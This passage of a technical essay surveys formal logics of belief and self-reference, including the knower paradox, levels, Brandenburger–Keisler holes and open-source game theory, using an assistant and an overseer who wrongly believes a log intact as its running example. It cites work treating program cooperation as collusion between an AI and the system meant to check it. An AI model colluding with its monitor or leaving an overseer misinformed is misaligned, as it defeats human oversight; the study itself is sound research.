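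- If the theory proves φ, the agent knows φ.

He also adds one of two conditions on belief. In the first logic, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it does not know φ. In the second, weaker logic, an agent that believes φ must not know that it does not know φ.

This is a reasonable model of cautious belief, but the knowledge half still satisfies both of Montague's principles, truth (second on the list) and necessitation (last). Ahrenbach also accepts that self-referential sentences can be about knowledge as easily as belief, so the language has a sentence D equivalent to "the agent does not know D". Montague's five-line proof then derives a contradiction without using positive introspection, so both logics are inconsistent for the agents Ahrenbach designed them for.

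| Argument | What it needs besides diagonal sentences | Does it apply to Ahrenbach's logics? |
|---|---|---|
| Montague | Truth, necessitation | Yes, to knowledge |
| Kaplan and Montague | Truth, knowledge of truth, closure | Yes, to knowledge |
| Thomason | Closure, belief in logic and arithmetic, positive introspection, trust in one's own beliefs | No |
| Löb's theorem with consistency | Closure, necessitation, positive introspection, consistency | No |

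Positive introspection takes us from "the agent believes D" to "the agent believes that it believes D", but necessitation does too if the theory proves that the agent believes D. The proof of Thomason's result therefore needs positive introspection at line 5 only if the theory lacks necessitation. Ahrenbach's logics avoid that result for belief because they do not make the agent trust all its beliefs. However, applying necessitation to the truth principle in these logics does make the agent know that whatever it knows is true.

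Ahrenbach supports his safety claim with a counterexample to Löb's theorem. At a world w, the agent considers a world v possible, and at v the agent considers only v possible. The sentence p is false at v. At w the agent then believes Bp → p but does not believe p. If these are the only arrows for belief, the example is also a model of KD45, which Ahrenbach rejects as unsafe. The model shows only that Löb's theorem cannot be proved without diagonal sentences, and KD45 is also safe by that standard.

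Without principles for knowledge, the basic principles for belief (closure under implication, consistency and necessitation) are compatible with diagonal sentences. The Friedman–Sheard theory of truth, on which Gorbow builds his own system, is consistent and has a predicate that satisfies all three. Ahrenbach could therefore have had a reflective believer, but adding knowledge requires a further restriction. He considers giving up the truth principle but decides against it because he thinks this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. If the truth principle keeps its usual form, either necessitation or the diagonal sentences must be restricted.

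## Layered languages and other ways to stay consistent

The oldest way to control diagonal sentences comes from Alfred Tarski, who proposed it for truth in the 1930s. A truth predicate for a language L belongs in a richer language M, which contains L, names for L's sentences and the predicate "true in L". M has no predicate for truth in M. That predicate belongs in a still richer language, and so on without end.

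### Levels of belief

The same construction works for belief. Level 0 contains the sentences that don't mention belief, such as d, "the log is gone". Each higher level n adds a predicate Belₙ that applies only to sentences of levels below n. In the log story, "O believes that the log is intact" becomes Bel₁(O, ⌜¬d⌝), and "A believes that O believes this" becomes Bel₂(A, ⌜Bel₁(O, ⌜¬d⌝)⌝).

If the language can edit its own sentences, it still has a diagonal sentence D₁ equivalent to ¬Bel₁(O, ⌜D₁⌝). But D₁ contains Bel₁, so it belongs to level 1, and Bel₁ applies only to level-0 sentences. If Bel₁ is false of everything outside level 0, D₁ is true simply because it is not a level-0 sentence. O can even believe D₁, because Bel₂(O, ⌜D₁⌝) does not contradict ¬Bel₁(O, ⌜D₁⌝). Montague's proof fails for the same reason, since its last line is now "the agent knows₂ D₁", which does not contradict the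 earlier line "the agent does not know₁ D₁".

### What protects chains of contexts

Belief contexts are also layered, but their layers continue inwards without end. Context A has names for the sentences of AO, AO has names for those of AOA, and so on. Tarski's hierarchy instead starts from a bottom language that has no truth predicate.

The missing bottom could lead to paradox. Albert Visser showed in 1989 that a hierarchy of truth predicates without a bottom can be paradoxical even if no language describes itself. *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* (Laan, 2025) presents a version by Halbach and Zhang that needs no arithmetic. In outline, suppose that every level n contains a sentence Yₙ, "Yₘ is untrue for every level m further in than n". If Yₙ is true, all the Ys further in are untrue, including Yₙ₊₁. But all the Ys further in than level n+1 are then untrue too, which makes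 Yₙ₊₁ true. This is a contradiction, so every Y must be untrue. But then Y₀ is true, which is also a contradiction. An innermost level would avoid the paradox, because its Y would be true, with nothing further in, and all the others would be untrue.

Belief contexts avoid this paradox because each context has names only for the sentences one level further in, and no context can generalise over all the contexts beyond that level.

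To see how much the separate languages contribute, suppose that all contexts share one language, which can name and edit all its own sentences. Every context then contains the equivalence D ↔ ¬Bel(O, ⌜D⌝). With only the two reflection rules, which carry φ between O's context and "O believes φ" one context out, a belief in D leads to this:

1. ε: Bel(O, ⌜D⌝), assumed.
2. O: D, from 1 by reflection down.
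3. O: ¬Bel(O, ⌜D⌝), from 2 by the equivalence in O.

Lines 1 and 3 would contradict each other in a single context, but they belong to different ones. Line 3 is about OO, the context for what O thinks O believes. O believes D but is wrong about whether it does, so the diagonal sentence has only moved the problem one context inwards.

No other proof from these rules reaches a contradiction either. Any proof uses finitely many contexts, so we can choose a depth it does not reach and let nobody believe anything there. We then work outwards, making Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝) true in each context exactly when φ is true in a's context one step further in. Both reflection rules hold, and every context has a consistent description. D is true in O exactly when it is false in OO, so its truth value alternates along the chain. This is the idea behind Gupta and Herzberger's revision semantics. Gorbow reports that Halbach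 used it to find a model for every finite part of the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth.

Now read Bel as knowledge and give every context the truth principle, Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝) → φ:

1. ε: Bel(O, ⌜D⌝) → D, by truth.
2. ε: ¬Bel(O, ⌜D⌝), from 1 and the equivalence.
3. ε: D, from 2 and the equivalence.
4. O: D, by the same reasoning in O.
5. ε: Bel(O, ⌜D⌝), from 4 by reflection up, which contradicts 2.

This is Montague's proof, with line 4 partly replacing necessitation. Line 4 requires O to reason about itself exactly as ε reasons about O. If ε has the truth principle but O does not, the proof stops at line 3, and D is a truth that O does not believe. This weaker system is consistent. Suppose, for example, that O believes exactly what follows from the facts about editing and the reflection rules. All of these beliefs are true, and ε can assert that they are. A can therefore treat O as infallible,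 provided A does not also assume that O treats itself as infallible.

Ordinary belief leads to a contradiction even without a truth principle if the contexts have the bridge rules for KD45. Suppose that ε: Bel(O, ⌜D⌝). Reflection down gives O: ¬Bel(O, ⌜D⌝), as before, but the rule for positive introspection also gives O: Bel(O, ⌜D⌝). The consistency rule carries this contradiction from O to ε, so ε: ¬Bel(O, ⌜D⌝), and D follows. The same reasoning in O gives O: D, and reflection up then gives ε: Bel(O, ⌜D⌝), which contradicts the earlier result. Chains with only the reflection rules can therefore share a self-referential language consistently, but chains that match the usual logic of belief cannot.

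### What levels cannot express

Saul Kripke gave the standard objection to levels in 1975. Suppose Richard Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false," and John Dean, his former White House counsel, says the same of Nixon. Nixon's sentence must be at a higher level than everything Dean says about Watergate, including Dean's sentence about Nixon. But Dean's sentence must also be at a higher level than Nixon's, so no assignment of levels satisfies both requirements.

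The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose that A believes "everything O believes about me is false" and O believes the same about A. Neither sentence can receive a level, but in the log story both have clear truth values:

- A rightly believes that O believes the log is intact. O's sentence is therefore false, because A has a true belief about O.
- O's only other belief about A is that A believes the log is intact, which is also false. A's sentence is therefore true.

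Similar sentences cause trouble when the facts are different. If these two sentences were the only beliefs that A and O had about each other, one would have to be true and the other false, but nothing would determine which. If A instead believed that everything O believes about A is true, and O's sentence stayed the same, every assignment of truth values would lead to a contradiction. Whether such sentences are safe depends on what else the agents believe, so nobody can identify the safe ones from their wording alone, and levels exclude the safe ones along with the rest.

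Even a one-sided claim needs a level. If A says with Bel₃ and a matching truth predicate that everything O believes about A is false, A's claim covers only O's beliefs at levels 0 to 2. A true belief of O's at level 4 would not count against it. Some general statements have no adequate version at any level:

- **"O has some false belief."** A can say this about any particular level. The claim that O has a false belief at some level or other would need an infinite disjunction.
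- **"O believes everything that I believe."** This is one of A's own beliefs if A accepts it, but it cannot fall within its own range.
- **"It is common knowledge that the log is gone."** The usual definition applies a knowledge predicate to a sentence that contains the term it is defining.

Gorbow objects that levels are hard to justify philosophically and cripple reasoning with useful self-referential formulas, such as definitions of common knowledge.

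Chains of contexts can contain the Nixon and Dean sentences, but they change what the sentences are about. In context A, "what O believes" refers to the contents of AO. In AO, "what A believes" refers to the contents of AOA. So O's sentence, as A represents it, is about the beliefs that A thinks O attributes to A, and doesn't refer to the sentence in context A. The circularity returns if someone in ε uses a single truth predicate to judge the two actual beliefs against each other.

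### Limiting the axioms

Laan lists four ingredients of Montague's paradox: the truth principle, necessitation, diagonal sentences and classical logic. Giving up only the law of excluded middle does not avoid the paradox, because the proof also works in intuitionistic logic, which lacks that law. Proposals that don't change the logic limit one of the first three ingredients, or the range of sentences to which they apply.

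In the 1980s, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque restricted the truth principle and the other axioms to sentences that are translations of modal formulas. Their translation replaces the modal operator K with a knowledge predicate, so "K φ" becomes Know(⌜φ′⌝), where φ′ is the translation of φ. D is still a sentence of the language, but it applies Know to the result of an editing operation, which no translated formula does. The truth principle therefore does not cover D, and Montague's proof cannot take its first step.

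This gives the predicate version all the theorems of the original modal logic, at any depth of nesting, but little more. The language has variables for sentences, so it can express "O has some false belief", but this sentence is not a translation of a modal formula. So even if A knows that O has some false belief, we cannot use the truth principle to conclude that O has one.

Morreau and Kraus (1998), in *Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes*, consider that solution incomplete for this reason. They define a wider class of sentences to which the axioms can safely apply, including sentences that quantify over what agents know and believe. An assistant needs such quantification when it suspects a mistake but doesn't know which one. The class must still exclude D as long as truth and necessitation apply to everything in it. Anyone who adds a sentence to such a system must therefore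 check its form before applying the axioms to it.

Perlis asks what could justify such a boundary. He argues that if an intuitive picture of knowledge supports an axiom, it should support the axiom for every sentence in the language, unless the picture itself contains a reason for the exception. The need for consistency alone is not such a reason. This is a fair complaint about the theory of knowledge, though it may not matter to an engineer who only needs a safe reasoning system.

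### Keeping self-reference and weakening the principles

Belief operators can also lead to contradiction. Grim's operator on sentences stayed consistent, but Perlis shows that the contradiction returns if the language also has a truth predicate, even a restricted one. His predicate, which follows work by Paul Gilmore and Kripke, blocks the liar paradox by making True(⌜φ⌝) equivalent to a version of φ in which every denial that a sentence is true becomes an assertion that the sentence's negation is true.

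The trouble is that an operator and a truth predicate together behave like a knowledge predicate. If K is the operator, "K True(x)" means that the agent knows that the sentence named by x is true, and x can be any name. The argument takes four steps:

1. R ↔ ¬K True(⌜R⌝), a diagonal sentence.
2. True(⌜R⌝) ↔ R. The exception does not apply, because the negation in R attaches to K and not directly to True.
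3. K True(⌜R⌝) ↔ K R, from 2 by necessitation and closure.
4. R ↔ ¬K R, from 1 and 3.

Montague's proof now applies to the operator. This matters for nested belief because the obvious way to express "O has some false belief" with an operator is ∃x(B_O True(x) ∧ ¬True(x)), which uses the truth predicate that exposes the operator to paradox.

Perlis proposes separating the truth principle from necessitation. In a theory he calls STAT, "the agent believes φ" means that the agent's own theory proves φ. Belief obeys necessitation, closure and positive introspection. Knowledge is defined as true belief, so it obeys the truth principle. Neither predicate obeys both of the principles that Montague's proof relies on, and beliefs can be nested to any depth.

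Because belief in STAT is provability, Löb's theorem rules out every nontrivial statement of the form "if I believe φ, then φ". Perlis thinks a sensible agent needs some of these statements. Someone might have good grounds for accepting "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one" without believing that they have an elder brother. STAT also has trouble with new information, because adding an axiom can change what the agent can prove, but the belief predicate still describes proofs in the old theory.

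His other theory, DYNA, allows any collection of statements of the forms Bφ → φ and φ → Bφ, provided that φ does not mention belief. It is consistent because "the agent believes φ" can be read as "φ is true" for all these sentences. DYNA lets the agent trust its own beliefs about elder brothers, but it does not help A reason about what O believes A believes, because φ cannot be about beliefs.

Perlis also proves that no agent whose theory allows diagonal sentences can know exactly what it does and does not believe. Suppose a theory proves Bφ whenever it proves φ, and proves ¬Bφ whenever it does not prove φ. Let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬BD. If the theory proves D, it also proves BD, which contradicts D. If it does not prove D, it proves ¬BD and therefore proves D. An assistant whose theory allows diagonal sentences will sometimes be unable to infer that it lacks a belief, no matter how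 well it records its beliefs.

He left open whether a consistent theory could prove Bφ exactly when it proves φ and also contain nontrivial statements of the form Bφ → φ. The Friedman–Sheard theory does both, if its truth predicate counts as a belief predicate. It proves True(⌜φ⌝) exactly when it proves φ, and it proves True(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence of arithmetic, including those it cannot decide. But the predicate is a poor model of belief because it holds of either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ, which means an agent with such beliefs could never be undecided.

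### An untyped knowledge predicate

Gorbow uses the Friedman–Sheard predicate for truth and adds a separate knowledge predicate, K, that applies to every sentence in the language. He replaces the truth principle K(⌜φ⌝) → φ with K(⌜φ⌝) → True(⌜φ⌝). Necessitation and closure under implication hold without restriction. He calls the system "genuinely untyped" because its axioms also quantify over all sentences, including those that contain K.

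With the new truth principle, the system still proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for sentences that fit into a hierarchy of truth predicates, and an optional axiom extends this to many sentences about knowledge. The exception is D, which is equivalent to ¬K(⌜D⌝). If the agent knows D, then True(⌜D⌝) follows, but the system cannot infer D from True(⌜D⌝). Laan points out that any solution of this kind must leave that inference unprovable.

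The system can prove neither D nor its negation:

- A proof of D would give K(⌜D⌝) by necessitation, which contradicts D.
- A proof of ¬D would give K(⌜D⌝) and therefore True(⌜D⌝). But the theory of truth would also turn the proof of ¬D into True(⌜¬D⌝), and its truth predicate never holds of both a sentence and its negation.

Common knowledge needs no special axioms here, because the fixed-point lemma guarantees that a predicate satisfying the usual self-referential definition exists. Gorbow proves that any two such predicates are equivalent and that common knowledge is closed under implication. A single formula could therefore express the wise men's shared beliefs, which previously needed an extra context.

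Positive introspection has to change too, because its usual form, K(⌜φ⌝) → K(⌜K(⌜φ⌝)⌝), contradicts the rest of the system when φ is D. Gorbow's optional replacement is that if an agent knows that φ is true, it knows that it knows φ. The difference also matters outside paradoxes. For example, if O knows the sentence on line 12 of A's notes but does not know which sentence is on that line, O cannot know "I know the sentence on line 12".

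Each finite part of the Friedman–Sheard theory has a model with the ordinary natural numbers, but the whole theory does not. Vann McGee showed in 1985 that theories of this kind prove that some number has a certain property, while also proving for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that it lacks that property. These results don't formally contradict each other, but at least one of them is false if the theory's numbers are the ordinary ones.

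### Names that nobody can edit

Johannes Stern keeps both the truth principle and necessitation for every sentence, but restricts the names. As Laan describes Stern's framework, each sentence has an official name with no internal structure, and the knowledge predicate applies to these names. Arithmetic can still assign a code number to each sentence and yield a sentence D equivalent to ¬Know(n), where n is D's code. But n is not D's official name, so Know(n) does not mean that the agent knows D. The language also has no way to edit official names, so it cannot build a diagonal sentence from them.

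Stern shows that his models validate the same principles as propositional modal logic under the same conditions on the arrows between worlds. This answers Montague's claim that we would have to give up virtually all of modal logic if necessity were a predicate. The models fix the meaning of the predicate in rounds. A sentence with quotations nested n deep reaches its final truth value by round n + 2, so every sentence settles after finitely many rounds.

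Laan raises two objections. One concerns beliefs about a particular thing, such as O's belief that a certain file is intact, however O refers to the file. Expressing such beliefs requires a two-place predicate, Sat(⌜φ(x)⌝, x), which means that the agent knows φ of x. Let q be the name of the formula ¬Sat(x, x). The truth principle for Sat gives Sat(q, q) → ¬Sat(q, q), so ¬Sat(q, q) follows. Necessitation then gives Sat(q, q), a contradiction. The proof only substitutes q for the variable x and uses no arithmetic or editing function, so blocking diagonal sentences does not prevent the contradiction for this kind of belief.

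Laan's other objection is that the official names are supposed to refer to sentences, but the framework becomes inconsistent if enough true statements about how to quote and edit those sentences are added. Simple operations such as negating a sentence are safe, and how much more Stern could allow is an open question. Laan recognises that Stern was showing what a predicate approach could preserve, not recommending this framework as the best one. The objection is still serious for an assistant that stores its beliefs as text, because the assistant can copy, search and edit its stored sentences, and a logic built on Stern's names could not describe everything it does to them.

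The table compares the proposals by what they can express and which principles they restrict.

| Approach | Expressive power | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Layered languages | Nested beliefs of any fixed level; generalisations over lower levels | Statements about all levels at once; mutual statements like Nixon's and Dean's |
| Contexts with one shared language and only the reflection rules | Nested beliefs and diagonal sentences | The truth principle in every context; positive introspection combined with consistency |
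| des Rivières and Levesque | Everything in the original modal logic; other sentences exist, but the axioms do not cover them | Axioms for sentences that quantify over beliefs |
| Morreau and Kraus | Nested beliefs and some quantification over beliefs | Axioms for sentences outside a specified class |
| Perlis, STAT | Nested beliefs, quantification and diagonal sentences | Trust in one's own beliefs; necessitation for knowledge |
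| Perlis, DYNA | Beliefs about anything except beliefs, with trust in them | Principles for nested beliefs |
| Gorbow | Nested knowledge, quantification, diagonal sentences and common knowledge | The step from "φ is known" to φ for some self-referential sentences; unrestricted positive introspection |
| Stern | Everything in propositional modal logic, with a predicate | Editing of named sentences; a safe extension to beliefs about particular things |

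## Two agents who model each other completely

All the remedies so far limit what an agent's language can do with its own sentences. Two agents can run into a paradox even if neither has names for sentences, provided that each must be able to model everything the other might believe. In 2006, Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, identified a combination of beliefs that two players cannot have:

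> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An assumption here is a strongest belief, one that implies all the agent's other beliefs. If Bob assumes that the log is gone, he believes this and whatever follows from it, but nothing else. To see the problem, ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong:

- If she does, then what she takes Bob to assume is correct, because he assumes that she believes exactly this. So she does not believe that his assumption is wrong.
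- If she does not, then what she takes Bob to assume is incorrect. So she does believe that his assumption is wrong.

### The proof with states instead of sentences

This informal argument relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs, but Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof needs only her beliefs about Bob and his about her. A belief model has a set of possible states for each player. Each of Ann's states "sees" the states of Bob's that she considers possible when in it, and Bob's states see Ann's in the same way. Every state sees at least one of the other player's states, and each player has at least one state that does not see all of the other's. A player believes a statement if it is true of every state that the player's current state sees. The player assumes the statement if it is true of those states and no others.

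Bob's assumption about Ann is wrong if her actual state is not among those he considers possible. Let D(x) mean that in state x, Ann considers possible only states of Bob's in which he does not consider x possible. This formalizes "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Now suppose that in state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, the states of Ann's that he considers possible are exactly those where D is true.

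- If D is true at x, take any state y that x sees. Since y sees all the D-states, it sees x. But D(x) rules this out.
- If D is false at x, then x sees some y that sees x back. Since y sees only D-states, D is true at x after all.

So Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D. A belief model is complete for a language, in Brandenburger and Keisler's sense, if each player has a state for assuming every statement about the other player that the language can express and that is true of some state. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which can describe what each state sees. A statement is a "hole" if it is true of some state of one player but the other player has no state in which they assume it.

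Counting alone would give a weaker result. By Cantor's theorem, a set has more subsets than members, so there cannot be a state for every set of states. But a language with a finite or countable vocabulary has only countably many formulas, and an infinite model has enough states for all of them, so the holes come from what the language can express.

They are also not exotic. Every belief model has a hole at one of these six statements:

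- a tautology
- Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

Completeness does not require Bob to have a state that assumes D unless D is true in some state. The list includes the simpler statements because a model with no holes at the first four must contain a state where D is true.

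### Languages that do have complete models

Brandenburger and Keisler also show how far the requirement has to be weakened before a model exists.

| Requirement | Does a model exist? |
|---|---|
| Each player can assume every possible first-order statement about the other | No |
| Each player can believe, but not necessarily assume, every possible statement about the other | Yes |
| Ann can assume every possible statement about Bob, with no requirement on Bob | Yes |
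| Each player can assume every possible statement that does not mention what states see | Yes, with infinitely many states and a countable vocabulary |
| Each player can assume every possible statement in a language with "and", "or", quantifiers, "believes" and "assumes", but no negation | Yes |

Belief is easier than assumption because when Ann is in a state that sees only one of Bob's states, she believes everything that is true of that state. If, for each of Bob's states, Ann has a state that sees only that one, she can believe any statement that is true of at least one of his states.

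The language without negation is the most useful for nested belief, since it can still express what Ann believes Bob assumes. It cannot express D, but it can express the opposite, that Ann's state sees a state of Bob's that sees hers.

Complete models matter in practice to game theorists because two well-known justifications of backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first, assume that the players' belief model is complete. Both effectively restrict the players' language to make such a model possible. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether some logic can express notions such as rationality, have complete models for every game, and still justify the usual solutions.

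### What replaces self-reference

D contains no name for itself and no editing function, and neither player needs beliefs about their own beliefs. In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) show that two other features serve the same purpose.

The first feature is a path that leaves Ann's state, passes through a state of Bob's and returns. Let x R x′ mean that Ann in state x considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x′ possible. D(x) is then "not x R x". The second feature is completeness, which lets states serve as names for statements. If Ann in state x₀ believes that Bob assumes p, then x₀ R x holds exactly when p is true at x. The state x₀ therefore represents p, much as ⌜φ⌝ names φ.

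The two-person paradox thus reduces to a one-person diagonal argument that F. William Lawvere put in a general form in 1969. Suppose every statement about the members of a set has a member that represents it. Some member c then represents "not x R x", so c R x holds exactly when x R x does not. Substituting c for x gives the contradiction "c R c exactly when not c R c". Cantor's theorem and Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves use the same argument.

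Lawvere proved that if every statement has a representative, then every operation on truth values has a fixed point, meaning a value the operation leaves unchanged. Negation has no fixed point in classical or intuitionistic logic, so applying the result to negation gives a contradiction. But operations built without negation never turn a truer input into a less true output, and such operations have fixed points under general conditions. Abramsky and Zvesper use this to explain why languages without negation escape the paradox.

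They also extend the argument to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something about Ann. The argument works for any number of agents, as long as the chain returns to its starting point. This qualifies Brandenburger and Keisler's claim that the problem intrinsically involves several players. Their models leave out what each player believes about herself, so the shortest chain that returns to Ann goes through Bob. If Ann had to have a state for every assumption about her own states, Lawvere's argument would apply to her alone.

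### The strangest thing Bob believes

In the draft paper *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, Holliday and Pacuit (2016) instead trace the problem to the definite description "Bob's assumption", which is short for "the strongest proposition that Bob believes". Denying that Bob has a strongest belief doesn't avoid the paradox, because the argument works just as well with "the strangest proposition that Bob believes", which need not imply anything else he believes.

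Let F be the sentence "Ann believes that Bob's strangest belief is false". Suppose Ann believes that Bob's strangest belief is F, and let B stand for what Ann believes.

1. F ↔ B¬F, because Ann takes Bob's strangest belief to be F.
2. B¬F → ¬F, because F is about Ann's own beliefs and she is never wrong about those.
3. ¬F, from 1 and 2.
4. B¬F, from 3 by negative introspection, because F says that she has a certain belief.
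5. F, from 1 and 4, which contradicts 3.

This proof uses the de dicto reading of F, as a belief about whatever Bob's strangest belief may be. Holliday and Pacuit also derive a contradiction for the de re reading.

Line 1 has the same form as the diagonal sentence in Kaplan and Montague's knower paradox, E ↔ Know(⌜¬E⌝). Arithmetic makes the equivalence a theorem in the paradox, whereas line 1 follows from what Ann happens to believe about Bob. Necessitation therefore does not apply to line 1, and the argument uses negative introspection instead.

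Ann might be a contrarian who rejects whatever Bob believes, and Bob might know that. The contradiction appears only when Ann believes this account of Bob. KD45 has no model in which she does, just as it has no model in which O learns how the noon alarm works.

Holliday and Pacuit's analysis uses only Ann's beliefs and any suitable description, but it requires Ann to be perfectly introspective, whereas Brandenburger and Keisler's requires the notion of assumption and no introspection. So if Ann were less than perfectly introspective, the argument about Bob's strangest belief would no longer work, but belief models would still have holes.

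### A version without a circle

*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (Karimi, 2016) replaces Ann and Bob with two infinite sequences of players. For every i, player Aᵢ believes that Bᵢ assumes that, for every j greater than i, Aⱼ believes that Bⱼ's assumption is wrong. No player's assumption is about itself or any earlier player. The pattern comes from Stephen Yablo's paradox (1993), in which each sentence states that all later ones are untrue, as in the hierarchy of truth predicates without a bottom.

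Karimi's informal argument has a gap where it moves from "A₁ believes that B₁'s assumption is correct" to the conclusion that the assumption is correct. The assumption here concerns other players' beliefs, which A₁ may be wrong about, whereas in the original paradox it concerned Ann's own beliefs, about which she could not be mistaken.

His formal version avoids this gap by returning to two players and letting time run forward. At every moment, Ann believes that Bob assumes that D will be true at all later moments. Suppose that Ann is in state x and that D is true at x from some moment onwards. At that moment, the states of Bob's that x sees must see x, which makes D false. So there is no moment from which D stays true. But then the states of Bob's that x sees never see x, so D is true at every moment, which contradicts this.

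In Karimi's timed version, each assumption is only about later moments, so none depends on itself. But the relations between the players are still circular. The path from Ann's state through Bob's leads back to the same state of Ann's, and the proof needs this return.

### Non-classical replies

Since negation causes the contradiction, another response is to change the logic of negation. In 2015, Can Başkent studied the paradox using set theories that allow sets to contain themselves, and using paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. According to Karimi's summary, the paradox persists in both settings but has different properties in each.

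Paraconsistent logic limits the damage from a paradox that persists. A model can include a state where Ann both believes and does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, without also implying that the log is both gone and intact. This helps an assistant because one paradoxical belief would not spoil its predictions about everything else. But the assistant could not usefully predict the paradoxical belief itself, or Ann's next action if it depends on that belief, because the model would support both answers.

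Michael Caie responds to a related paradox by restricting the law of excluded middle for some claims about what an agent believes. Holliday and Pacuit leave open whether this also works for their own paradox. Moving to intuitionistic logic would not be enough, as with Montague's paradox.

### Why finite chains of contexts are safe

Belief contexts do not need a change of logic here, because none of their rules requires completeness. In the log story, A does not need a context for every assumption about A that O could express. A finite set of contexts will have many gaps, but these do not make it contradictory.

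This protection does not depend on contexts being unable to express "assumes". The closure rule in the wise men puzzle nearly expresses it by treating a list of sentences as everything relevant that an agent believes. But that rule concerns the completeness of one agent's actual beliefs, and the paradox arises only from completeness in Brandenburger and Keisler's sense, which concerns the whole range of beliefs an agent could have.

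Lorini's model of all possible belief bases is not a counterexample either. The sentences in one belief base can mention what is in others, but D is about which states the agents consider possible.

The drawback is that O may hold an assumption for which A has no context. A can add one when it notices the gap, but the enlarged model will also lack a context for some assumption if its language can describe both agents' beliefs in first-order terms. The assistant's designer therefore has to choose which views of the assistant to represent, and it is always possible that the overseer holds one that was left out.

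### Programs that read each other's source code

Software agents can sometimes inspect each other directly. Open-source game theory studies programs that receive each other's source code before acting. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

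Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs can avoid this result. His simplest example cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies will cooperate, and rewriting one to defect would make the other defect too. However, the program also defects against one that behaves identically but is written slightly differently.

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", bases its choice on its opponent's behaviour instead. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though each must prove what the other will do, which depends on what the other can prove.

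The reason is a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which Critch published in 2019. Let φ[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose that the proof system proves, for all k above some threshold, "if φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ[k] is true". Then φ[k] does have such a proof for every large enough k. The argument for DupocBot goes as follows:

1. Let φ[k] be "DupocBot, with limit k, cooperates with its copy".
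2. If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so φ[k] is true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the program's code.
4. By the bounded theorem, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols if k is large enough.
5. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem was an obstacle for a believer because it ruled out trusting one's own judgment on an open question, but DupocBot makes use of it. Its code makes "if there is a short proof of cooperation, I cooperate" true, and the theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Like the languages that admit complete belief models, this self-reference contains no negation, so it has a consistent solution.

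Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make such results more rigorous in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Earlier work left the proof system partly unspecified and assumed that it could check its own proofs efficiently. They define a specific one, ordinary arithmetic with symbols for the two actions, and prove a weaker efficiency bound that is still sufficient. They also checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

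Their main new result concerns CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. In their system, swapping the actions throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first need a proof that the defector cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

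| DupocBot's opponent | DupocBot | Opponent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates, for large k | Cooperates | A short enough proof exists |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | A false statement has no proof |
| DupocBot | Cooperates, for large k | Cooperates | Bounded Löb's theorem |
| CupodBot | Defects | Cooperates | Symmetry, and the system proves only truths |
| CupodTrollBot | Unknown | Cooperates | Depends on an open problem about proof length |

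The same symmetry means that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other for large k. Each finds a proof that the other will defect, and the proof is correct because both act on it. What the programs search for determines which statement becomes self-fulfilling, and here self-reference again settles the outcome, but the outcome is bad for both players.

Negation does not have to produce a contradiction either. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches, up to a length limit, for a proof that it defects against itself, and cooperates if it finds one. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, which cannot happen in a system that proves only truths. So the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true and has a proof, but every proof is longer than the limit, and Montague's argument would need one within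 it.

This gap between truth and short proof also explains the unknown entry in the table. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot can predict that cooperation only by proving within k symbols that a k-symbol search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. Of the 78 pairings in the twelve-program library, Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 and link the other nine to this kind of question.

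These results assume that each program can read the other's exact code and is committed to running its own. The search would take far too long in practice, so instead of running the programs, Duclaux and colleagues prove what they would do.

They relax the first assumption in experiments with eight simple programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signals were based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

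The exact thresholds depend on the chosen programs and the cooperation rule. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between these toy programs and neural networks. They treat the cooperation as a model of collusion, because an AI system meant to check another may instead cooperate with it.

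## A worked model of an assistant and its overseer

The log story has only two agents, so we can write out its belief contexts in full. Chains with the same agent twice in a row, such as AA, add nothing while both agents are right about their own beliefs. Without them, seven contexts take the model to depth three:

| Context | Whose view | The log | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
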